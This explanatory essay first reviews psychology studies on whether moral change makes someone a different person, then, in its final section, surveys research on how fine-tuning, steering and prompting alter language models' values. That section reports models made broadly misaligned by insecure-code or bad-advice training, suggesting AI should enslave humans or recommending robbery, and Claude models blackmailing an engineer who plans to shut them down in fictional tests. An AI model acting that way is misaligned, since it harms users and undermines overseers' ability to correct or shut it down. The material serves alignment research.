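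In a third study, 115 people also rated how important each belief was to them and how much losing it would change their relationships with people in their community. Accounting for expected changes in relationships reduced the difference between shared and controversial beliefs from 17 points to about 8, while accounting for personal importance reduced it to about 10. Heiphetz and colleagues conclude that relationships are the better explanation, which agrees with Strohminger's account of tracking social partners. But the two reductions are so close that personal importance remains a plausible alternative explanation.

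These experiments are about beliefs, though, and adults with frontal damage mostly keep such beliefs, as Mendez and colleagues found in frontotemporal dementia. Relatives who say a patient is no longer the same person are more likely to be reacting to how he treats them than to his beliefs about murder.

Participants in the first study gave nearly the same answers about themselves as about Chris. Their answers are evidence of what people expect, and Strohminger concedes that they might experience an actual change differently. Brain disease makes this hard to check. Someone who has lost all his memories cannot compare himself with his earlier self. People with frontotemporal dementia tend to describe their character as it was before the illness, so a man may feel that he is the same person while his wife feels that she lives with a stranger.

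### Children and other cultures

Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Who am I?*, asked whether the view develops during adolescence, when young people start to describe themselves more in moral terms. They tested 62 children aged eight to ten at a museum in the north-eastern United States, along with adults. The children answered by pointing to one of five stick figures, from the smallest for no change to the largest for a complete change. Like the adults, they thought that changing a shared moral belief, such as whether hitting is wrong, would change a person more than changing a controversial one, such as whether it is wrong to lie to be kind.

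People therefore seem to hold the view before adolescence. It need not be innate, because an eight-year-old has already heard many times that hitting is wrong. Unlike the children, the adults also thought that losing a good belief changes someone more than gaining one.

Most of the evidence from outside the West is about beliefs concerning souls. Strohminger reports that Hindus in India rate moral traits as more likely than other mental traits to move with a soul into a new body. They may have been repeating religious teaching, since Hinduism already makes the soul a person's moral centre. Tibetan Buddhists are a more interesting case because their religion denies that there is a lasting self. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues found that Tibetan monks denied a lasting self more strongly than lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus or Westerners. Yet Strohminger reports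 that Tibetan Buddhists also think moral traits are the most likely to survive a switch of souls.

This suggests the tendency does not depend on believing in a self. But Buddhists generally hold that the moral quality of one life affects the next, so religious teaching could also explain their answers. Questions about brain injury would be a better test, because no religion has a traditional answer about what happens to Jim after his transplant.

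### Replications and one failure

The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of attempts to repeat published studies, lists one direct replication of the 2014 paper and classes it as successful. That replication, *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025), also compared morality with ideology and religion. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) confirmed the related finding that people see changes for the better as truer to who someone really is.

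Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) had more trouble in *The moral self and moral duties*. They asked people to think of someone close to them, such as a husband or sister, and to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Each participant read one of three versions. In one, the swap affected neither mind; in another, both patients lost all their memories; and in the third, both lost their moral conscience. Participants then said which patient, if either, was really their loved one.

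In the first study, of 290 people, 18% said "neither" when nothing mental had changed, 32% when the patients had lost their memories and 40% when they had lost their conscience. In the second study, of 288 people, the figures were 26%, 31% and 33%, and the differences were not significant. Ratings of how much the patient with the loved one's brain was still that person did not differ significantly either. Everett and colleagues had preregistered the second study and used almost identical questions about identity, and they could not explain why the result did not replicate.

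One possible reason is that each participant considered only one change. In the pill experiment, people rated all 62 traits on one page, so they could compare psychopathy with riding a bike. People who read about a single dramatic loss have nothing to compare it with, and complete amnesia may seem enough to make someone a different person. The original transplant study also gave each participant only one change and did find a difference, but its 148 participants were split among five endings, so each group was small.

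*The Aesthetic Self* gives another reason to think the design matters. Its participants also considered one change each, and they first said how important that part of life was to them. Under these conditions, a change of taste in music or art could affect perceived identity in much the same way as a moral change, although preferences had scored low in the 2014 experiments. Asking about importance first may have inflated the effect, because people who have just said they care about music are likely to think that losing their taste for it would change them. Even so, it is much easier to show that people treat moral character as a large part of who someone is than that they put it above everything else.

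## The view that people are judging goodness or resemblance, not identity

When people say that a man who has lost his conscience is no longer the same person, they may mean that he is literally another individual, that he has become very unlike himself, or that the best of him has gone. Asking how far a patient is "still Jim" doesn't distinguish these meanings, so researchers have reworded the question and studied moral improvement as well as moral loss.

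### Turning Gage's story round

Some philosophers cite Gage as evidence that a large enough personality change seems to make someone a different person. If only the size of the change counts, an equally large change for the better should have the same effect. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested this with 140 people recruited online. Some read about a kind railway worker called Phineas who becomes cruel, and even enjoys harming people, after an iron spike goes into his head. The others read the same story, except that Phineas is cruel before the accident and kind afterward.

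Tobia wanted answers about numerical identity, so he added two characters who disagree. Art thinks that one person, Phineas, went through some changes. Bart thinks that Phineas died and that the man who exists after the accident is someone else. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

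The direction of the change therefore matters. Reading about a decline made people less sure that Phineas had survived, but both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so people still leaned towards thinking he had. Tobia does not feel that Gage became a different individual.

Tobia's second experiment used a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals, who will inherit large estates, signs a document giving the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Tobia also wrote a version in which the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. Among another 140 people, the average answer was 3.63 for Parfit's version and 2.85 for the reversed one. This makes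 sense if most of them approved of giving land to peasants. People who disapproved should have shown the opposite pattern.

*Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of one team's research, reports that Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found in 2016 that moral improvement, like moral decline, disrupted perceived identity more than memory loss did. This is compatible with Tobia's result, because Prinz and Nichols compared moral change with other kinds of change, while Tobia compared a moral change with its reverse. People may see a thug who becomes a saint as more changed than a man with amnesia, but less changed than a saint who becomes a thug.

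The effect of direction may not be limited to moral changes. Molouki (2015) suggests that negative changes of all sorts reduce a person's perceived continuity more than positive ones do. Tobia gives the example of Charlie in the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, a man with an intellectual disability who becomes brilliant after an operation and then loses his new intelligence. One critic describes the brilliant Charlie as the real one, set free, and another describes the decline as a death, even though Charlie at the end is very similar to Charlie at the beginning.

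### The good true self

The leading explanation for the asymmetry is that people believe everyone has a true self and that it is good. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that people readily attribute actions they approve of to someone's true self, but are reluctant to do so with actions they think immoral. Someone who thinks this way will see a miser's one generous gift as a sign of who he really is, and blame his meanness on habit or a hard childhood. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) report that the belief is stable across cultures and that people apply it to themselves as well as to others.

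De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, apply this to cases like Tobia's. People think a cruel man's good essence has emerged when he becomes kind, and that a kind man has lost his when he becomes cruel. They also report that beliefs about a good essence statistically account for people's answers about identity, whereas ratings of similarity do not. If so, resemblance can't be all that people are judging. But the paper's claim that people consistently regard the improved man as the same person is too strong, given what Prinz and Nichols found.

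The explanation also has a gap. If people can believe that a Phineas who was cruel before his accident had a good self buried inside him, they can believe the same of a Phineas who was kind before it and cruel afterwards. They would then judge him to be the same person whether he improved or got worse. To explain why the direction of the change matters, De Freitas and colleagues need to add that the later cruelty destroys the good self rather than hiding it. That is plausible after a severe brain injury, but the Russian's ideals faded with age, and direction mattered at least as much in his case.

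Christy, Kim and colleagues, in *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Perceptions of Moral Goodness and Knowledge of Others’*, found that judgements of goodness also depend on familiarity. They asked 150 people to read a student's description of a room-mate as either easy to know or a mystery. Readers rated the room-mate who was easy to know as much more moral and somewhat more competent. So a wife may rate her husband as less honest and loyal because she no longer feels that she knows him. Strohminger and Nichols, who studied the relatives of people with dementia, favoured the reverse order, in which moral change comes first and makes the person seem unfamiliar.

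### One individual or two

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many of these experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* repeats one of their examples, that if you tickle Jim as a baby and again as an adult, you have tickled the same person twice. Starmans and Bloom argue that people think a man who turns evil is still the same person in that sense, though he has become very different.

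De Freitas and colleagues answered that the relatives of Gage and of people with dementia really do feel that the person they loved has gone and only a shell remains, and are not speaking casually. In a reply published with that letter, Starmans and Bloom accepted that brain damage is serious, that severe dementia may destroy a person while the body lives on, and that a decline seems a greater change than an improvement. But they compared "no longer Gage" to "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally. They asked whether readers had ever known someone good who became immoral, and whether that person had then disappeared.

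This dispute is hard to settle in English because "the same person" can mean either the same individual or a person who is alike in character. Everett and colleagues explain that Lithuanian has separate expressions, *tas pats* for being the same individual and *toks pats* for being alike. *Folk concepts of person and identity* (2016), by Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika, used the pair to test the memory theory. Once the researchers had made the distinction explicit, Lithuanians were significantly more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

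Dranseika later used Lithuanian to study moral change with Nichols and Strohminger, who had proposed the essential moral self hypothesis. According to *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, a notice from INCET, an ethics centre in Kraków, they found that people who call a morally altered man dramatically different mean that he is "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact". The result is notable because Nichols and Strohminger's own 2014 paper had introduced the subject as one of numerical identity.

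In four studies with 2,446 people, published in 2022, Finlay and Starmans found a way to ask the question in English. They used simple examples about objects to illustrate the two meanings, then asked which meaning applied when a person changed. The answers indicated that the earlier findings had been about similarity. Most participants did say there was a different individual when someone else's entire brain or soul had replaced the original, although a substantial minority disagreed. This control shows that participants were willing to report a change of individual when they thought one had happened.

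In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues asked participants how many people a story described. In the first study, 301 people read Tobia's story with an added opening sentence, "Phineas grew up in Brooklyn", followed by the argument between Art and Bart. They were asked to leave Art, Bart and the doctors out of their count. In the second, 183 people read about Jim's brain transplant and answered a similar question. Schwenkler and colleagues reworded that story to say that the patient "has no moral conscience", because "has lost his moral conscience" would imply that he was the man who once had one. They excluded anyone who counted three or more people, which left 268 participants in the first study and 171 in the second.

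| Story | Average rating (1 = same person, 7 = not the same) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas becomes kind | 2.65 | 93.1% |
| Phineas becomes cruel | 3.32 | 92.0% |
| Jim's mind is unchanged | 1.93 | 86.0% |
| Jim's patient has no memories | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| Jim's patient has no conscience | 3.22 | 93.2% |

The ratings differed with the type of change, much as in the original studies, though the gap between losing memories and losing a conscience was not significant. The counts did not differ significantly. Most participants also agreed that the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn (or Chicago, in Jim's case), so they were attributing the earlier man's past to him.

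Someone could object that participants were counting bodies, since each story has only one main body. Schwenkler and colleagues did not include a story in which most readers would count two people, such as a complete change of brain. Finlay and Starmans did, so the objection is weaker against the two studies together than against either one alone.

### What "not truly Phineas" might mean

If people don't mean that another man has replaced Phineas, they may be talking about resemblance. Knobe offers an alternative in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. He starts with a physics professor who runs experiments and writes papers but ignores any evidence against her pet theory. People tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but that ultimately she is not truly one. A concept with two standards like this is a dual character concept. "Friend" is another example, but "second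 cousin" is not, because nobody can fail to live up to being a second cousin.

Knobe thinks people apply both standards to individuals. In one sense the cruel man is Phineas, and any bank clerk would give him access to Phineas's account. In another sense he is not truly Phineas, because he doesn't embody what was essential to Phineas.

Being truly Phineas differs from resembling him, because nothing can be more like Phineas than Phineas himself, but Phineas can fall short of his own ideals. A cruel man who becomes kind may therefore seem more truly Phineas than he was before. That would explain why it matters whether he changes for the better or the worse, which a simple count of changed features does not. On Knobe's account, criticizing the man for failing to be true to Phineas also makes sense only if he really is Phineas, since we don't make that complaint about a stranger.

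Families seem to use both standards without confusion. Urminsky and Bartels describe someone who says both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" and sees no inconsistency.

### Debts and marriage after an injury

Suppose Daniel borrows £10,000 and gets married, and then a head injury turns him cruel. If the injury killed Daniel and another man woke up in his body, the bank should claim the money from Daniel's estate, and his wife is a widow who can remarry without a divorce. If Daniel survived but changed, he still owes the money and is still her husband, so she would need a divorce to remarry, even if she has excellent reasons to leave him.

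In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked 289 Americans the question about debt. Their character takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket on the way home, and then needs the same sort of brain transplant as Jim. Some participants read that she had lost her moral conscience, and others that she had forgotten how to swim. Participants thought she had changed far more when she had lost her conscience. Yet overall, 87% said she still had to repay the loan and 92% said she had to pay the fine. These answers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

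The study did not ask about marriage, but Tobia remarks that even people who call the older Russian a different man would confidently say he is still married to the same woman. So most people would probably say that Daniel still owes the debt and is still married.

De Freitas and colleagues can reply that debts belong to a person's legal identity, which stays with the body even when the person no longer exists. Starmans and Bloom answer that if Fred's brain were transplanted into Bob's body, we would certainly give the resulting man a new legal identity, so legal identity doesn't depend only on the body.

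But people disagree about such cases more than this suggests. Protzko and colleagues asked 300 people about two women, Jane and Anne, whose brains surgeons had swapped after Jane took on a debt. Of the 257 who thought somebody should still pay, 50% would take all the money from the account linked to Jane's body, and 21% from the account linked to her mind. In a later study, lawyers, accountants and bank managers were even more inclined than other people to choose the account linked to the body. A participant could therefore think the woman without a conscience was a new individual and still expect her to repay the loan. The answers about debt are evidence against a change of numerical identity mainly because the Lithuanian and counting studies support the same conclusion.

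Everett and colleagues asked about duties to a loved one instead. In their story about swapped brains, there was only enough medicine to save one patient. When both patients had lost their conscience, 23% of participants would save neither, compared with 5% when both had lost their memories and 7% when neither mind had changed. Everett and colleagues argue that we have special duties to our mothers because of who they are, so a weaker sense of duty suggests a change of identity. In a second study, about taking a patient home to care for, 32% would choose neither patient after a loss of conscience and 28% after a loss of memory, but the difference was not significant.

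Even if the first result were reliable, it would be poor evidence about identity. If a husband becomes cruel, his wife may think she owes him less because of how he now treats people, without doubting that he is the man she married. Debts are a better test because a man owes the bank the same amount whether or not he is pleasant.

### Who is doing the judging

The effect also depends on who is judging. People with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight, and *Investigating the Moral Self* adds that the extra weight can disappear. Heiphetz and colleagues found that expected damage to relationships also matters.

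These differences are easy to explain if people are judging resemblance or goodness. Resemblance depends on which traits count, and someone who cares little about kindness won't find Daniel much altered by losing it. Daniel's wife has far more to lose from the change than his bank manager does, so she will probably find him far more changed. It would be strange if a person's values or closeness to Daniel determined whether there had been one individual or two. This evidence is indirect, though, because people might be judging identity by different theories, just as they disagree about Jane's debt.

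The same research team found that people are more willing to parole a violent prisoner whose moral values have improved than one whose behaviour has improved. This looks like a judgement about the prisoner's character. Anyone who thought a different individual had committed the crime would want to release him as innocent, whatever his values were.

### A test with three stages

An experiment modelled on Charlie's story could separate the three readings. Participants would read about a cruel man who becomes kind after an operation and then, years later, becomes cruel again after an injury, with the same grudges and sense of humour as at the start. They would compare the kind man and the final man with the original one, and count the people in the story. The readings predict different answers:

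1. If people are judging resemblance, they should say that the final man is more the same person as the original than the kind man was.
2. If they are judging goodness, they should say that the kind man was more truly himself than the final man is, even though the final man is much more like the original.
3. If they believe that moral decline replaces one individual with another, they should count at least two people.

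Some participants would read a version in which the man receives a stranger's whole brain. This would test whether they count two people when they believe there are two.

Researchers should also put such questions to relatives. The counting studies used online volunteers who read about imaginary strangers. A woman who has spent years looking after a husband with frontotemporal dementia might answer differently if asked whether she has been married to one man or two.

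### From common opinion to identity itself

Philosophers who want to argue from these judgements to the nature of identity must show that people think moral change affects numerical identity, and that people are right. The evidence is now strongly against the first claim, so common opinion gives little support to the theory that moral character makes someone numerically the same person. The theory might still be true, but it would need another argument.

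Tobia describes the choice at the second step. If the direction of change has nothing to do with identity, his results are a reason to distrust what people say about cases like Gage's. If direction does matter, then identity depends partly on what is good, and we can't establish who someone is before asking what he deserves. If Charlie survives his improvement but not his decline, for example, the man at the end is not the man at the beginning, although they are alike in almost every way and share a body and a past. That result is odd enough that it seems more reasonable to distrust the judgements.

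Parfit's work suggests a better use for these judgments. He distinguished two relations between a person's earlier and later selves, as Nichols explains. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or keeping an intention, and it comes in degrees. A woman may have many such links from each decade of her life to the one before, yet at eighty have very few to herself at fifteen. Connectedness therefore can't be identity, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, and it either holds or does not. Parfit thought that both relations matter more than identity, and that connectedness matters most.

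On this view, Daniel's wife can be right that she has lost much of her husband, even though he is alive and still married to her. *Withering Minds*, a paper on identity in dementia, cites Parfit's remark that there is no contradiction in saying "after his accident, he was no longer the same person". "He" refers to one man throughout, and "no longer the same person" describes how much he has changed.

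But Parfit's view doesn't explain why the direction of a change affects people's judgments. A cruel man who becomes kind may break as many links with his past as a kind man who becomes cruel. The first man's family celebrate because he is better, not because more of him has survived.

The difference matters for advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Tobia notes that a directive might seem not to apply to someone with Alzheimer's disease if she is no longer the person who signed it. His follow-up, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, found that whether a person changes for better or worse also affects people's judgements about such ethical questions. If "no longer the same person" only means that she has changed for the worse, the phrase gives no reason to treat the directive as a stranger's. The Brains Blog's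 *Neuroethics Symposium* on that paper adds the practical objection that directives would never apply if they did not apply to patients who are "no longer themselves".

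## How fine-tuning and prompting change a language model's values

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether a damaged brain is like an altered language model depends on what can be altered in the model. People can change the text it receives, the signals inside it while it runs, or the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Each kind of change can make a polite assistant recommend crimes in some of its answers.

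### Text, signals and weights

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next piece. The numbers passing through the layers are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for each text. Billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine what each layer does. Companies set most of the weights by pre-training, in which the model predicts each successive piece of an enormous amount of text and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

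Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers, and the owner wants blunter replies. She could prompt the model by putting an instruction or a few sample replies before each customer's message, which leaves the weights unchanged. An engineer could instead use activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it runs and changes neither the text nor the weights. Or the engineer could fine-tune the model by training it further on thousands of blunt replies. This changes the weights, so the model is blunt even when nobody asks it to be.

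In this section, a model's "values" are stable patterns in what it endorses and does. For example, a model values honesty in this sense if it recommends honesty in many different conversations and doesn't cheat on tasks when it has the chance. The experiments described below don't test whether a model cares about anything, which is a separate question.

### Bad code and broadly bad answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it does not act in line with human values and intentions.

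Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but weren't labelled as insecure. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

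The 20% rate is for a selection of questions, and the rate on a larger set was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Most answers were therefore still acceptable. The same question could get a kind answer one time and a malicious one the next, so this is a new tendency but hardly a settled set of values.

The effect also varied between models. It appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and, more weakly, in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Other training data made the effect more frequent. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time.

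A loss of restraint doesn't explain these results well. Betley's team compared their model with others trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. The insecure-code model refused a request for a napalm recipe, but it gave malicious answers to harmless questions, such as what it would wish for, much more often than the other models did.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made models broadly misaligned in ordinary tests. Since the second dataset contained the same insecure code, broad misalignment seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant. Slipping flawed code into a stranger's project implies carelessness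 or malice, whereas supplying it for a lesson is helpful.

### Personas inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that the effect did not depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Versions of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the fine-tuning was not simply undoing safety training.

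They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions and recorded the activations at a middle layer.
2. A separate program, called a sparse autoencoder, broke the activations down into features. Each feature is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers. The program had 2.1 million of them.
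3. They ranked the features by how much more active each had become after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered the models with each of these. A feature counted as a cause if adding it made the original model misbehave and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They selected the ten with the strongest effects.

The team interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that made it most active. The texts for the strongest feature were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

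This suggests how narrow training could have broad effects. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad car advice rewards any change that makes such advice more likely, and one easy change is to make a villain more active. Villains also give other kinds of harmful advice, so the model starts recommending robbery too. Some models that reason in writing before answering even mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning after being rewarded for wrong answers.

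Later work supports much of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same internal direction, and reports finding the relevant structure in a model before it was misaligned.

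However, Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and that no single feature reproduced any of the mixtures. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Describing fine-tuning as turning up one evil character is therefore too simple. The feature names are also the researchers' interpretations of long lists of text.

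Researchers can find such a direction without a sparse autoencoder. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Starting from a description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, researchers collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that do not. The persona vector *d* is the average of the first group minus the average of the second. To steer the model, they replace an activation *v* with

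v + m·d

where *m* sets the strength. A positive *m* gives more flattery and a negative *m* gives less. Researchers can also leave the activations alone and use the vector as a gauge, to see whether fine-tuning has shifted a model towards the trait.

### How much retraining undoes

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the tests that had revealed it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. When they fine-tuned it on correct health advice instead, the score was 0.5%.

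However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good advice on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the broader misbehaviour but left more of the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider range of tests, some misbehaviour had not quite returned to its starting level after 180 steps of retraining.

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether retrained models would misbehave in situations that resembled the original bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When the questions were formatted like a coding task, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%.

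Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training was much less effective. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time in the coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model answered general questions normally but sometimes gave malicious answers to questions about the sea.

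Even when the control training data had a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time to questions that resembled that data, though GPT-4o models rarely did. A model can therefore pass a test in one setting and fail it in another, so a few good answers don't show that fine-tuning has left its values unchanged.

### Training towards better conduct

Companies want good behavior to spread as widely as bad behavior did in these experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this. Some earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional tests where they could reach a goal by unethical means. In one test, an engineer plans to shut the model down, and the model can use information about his affair to blackmail him.

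The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation in similar situations, which reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. But training the model on situations so similar to the test did not improve its results on separate, broader audits.

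In another dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the model itself is never tempted. Training on this data worked as well as training on the set of temptations, which contained about 28 times as much text, and it also improved the audit results. Apparently, learning why blackmail is wrong prepares a model for new situations better than only seeing examples of an assistant refusing to blackmail.

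The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude produced the examples and revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct after training was 19%.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. However, the trained models had learned to describe Claude's character more completely than they had adopted it, since they answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

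Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that the effect of fine-tuning also depends on the documents a model was trained on beforehand. They trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Presumably the same examples of good behaviour can illustrate more than one principle, and the earlier documents influence which one the model learns.

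OpenAI has reported some of the broadest improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. A version whose added conversations were all about health also improved on tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks.

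These successes may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov's team, which tried many datasets and found that most of the simpler ones did not work well.

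Bad behaviour, like good behaviour, spreads unevenly, so it is misleading to say that bad behaviour spreads easily and good behaviour does not. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions bring out far more bad behaviour than others, and that a model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning partly predict which ones. People also judge the two by different standards. They would be alarmed if a model recommended robbery in one answer out of twenty, but would see little improvement if it newly resisted blackmail in one test out of twenty.

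### Bad examples in a prompt

A model can also become broadly misaligned without any change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a few pieces of bad financial or sports advice into prompts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it unrelated questions. Some prompts presented the advice as an assistant's earlier answers, and others presented the same words as documents to consult. The rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as earlier answers, but stayed below 1% when it appeared as documents.

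The difference remained when the team kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. After the financial advice, for example, the rates on these questions were 28.6% and 1.1%, so the model was doing more than continuing to give bad financial advice. The prompt had to suggest, much as the insecure code did in Betley's experiment, that the assistant behaves this way. Including the harmful text was not enough, since the documents contained the same text.

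A few examples can make some language models broadly misaligned, but current models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect of about 11 points for financial advice, and several other recent models showed none.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of how prompting and steering are related. They showed small models up to 128 examples of questions answered in character, for instance as a narcissist would answer them, and then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. They also steered the model towards or away from the character. Their account treats the model's answers as if they expressed a degree of belief that it should be playing the character:

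log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(strength of the evidence in the prompt)

Steering changes the first term on the right, and examples change the second. Because the terms add, two small changes can produce a large one. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of answering as the narcissist, which is odds of 1 to 99. If steering multiplies the odds by ten, the chance rises to about 9%. An equally strong set of examples has the same effect by itself. Steering and examples together multiply the odds by a hundred, which raises the chance to about 50%.

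The equation accurately predicted the models' answers in conditions the researchers had not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. But the main tests used yes-or-no questions about personality, which are very different from tests of behavior, and the study did not cover fine-tuning.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning and prompting can affect the same part of a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature, which became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, also becomes strongly active when a prompt tells a model to play an unrestrained character.

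The resemblance has limits. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering and tries to reproduce its effects. It finds that common steering methods differ from prompts because they push equally hard on every word, while a prompt affects some words more than others. Steering whose strength varied from word to word came closer to matching the effects of prompts. For complicated instructions, such as a request with several formatting rules, prompting still worked better than steering in one direction.

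### Persistence, strength and context

The three methods differ most clearly in whether their effects last. If the shop owner deletes her instruction or the engineer stops adding the steering pattern, the next customer gets the original model. After fine-tuning, every new conversation starts from the altered weights, and a developer who wants the old behaviour back must train the model again or restore a saved copy of the old weights. A company can make a prompt's effects last by putting it in front of every conversation, but the model is unchanged when run without it.

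It is harder to say which method is strongest, because the models, questions and scoring differed. The rate of misaligned answers rose more in Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few examples than it did in GPT-4o after 6,000 examples of insecure code. Steering has a practical limit, because a model steered too strongly writes nonsense. Wang and colleagues stopped increasing the strength when more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

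A fine-tuned model's character can still vary with context. Dubiński's models behaved well or badly depending on small cues in the prompt, even though their weights stayed the same. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In these cases, fine-tuning changes how the model responds to particular kinds of text.

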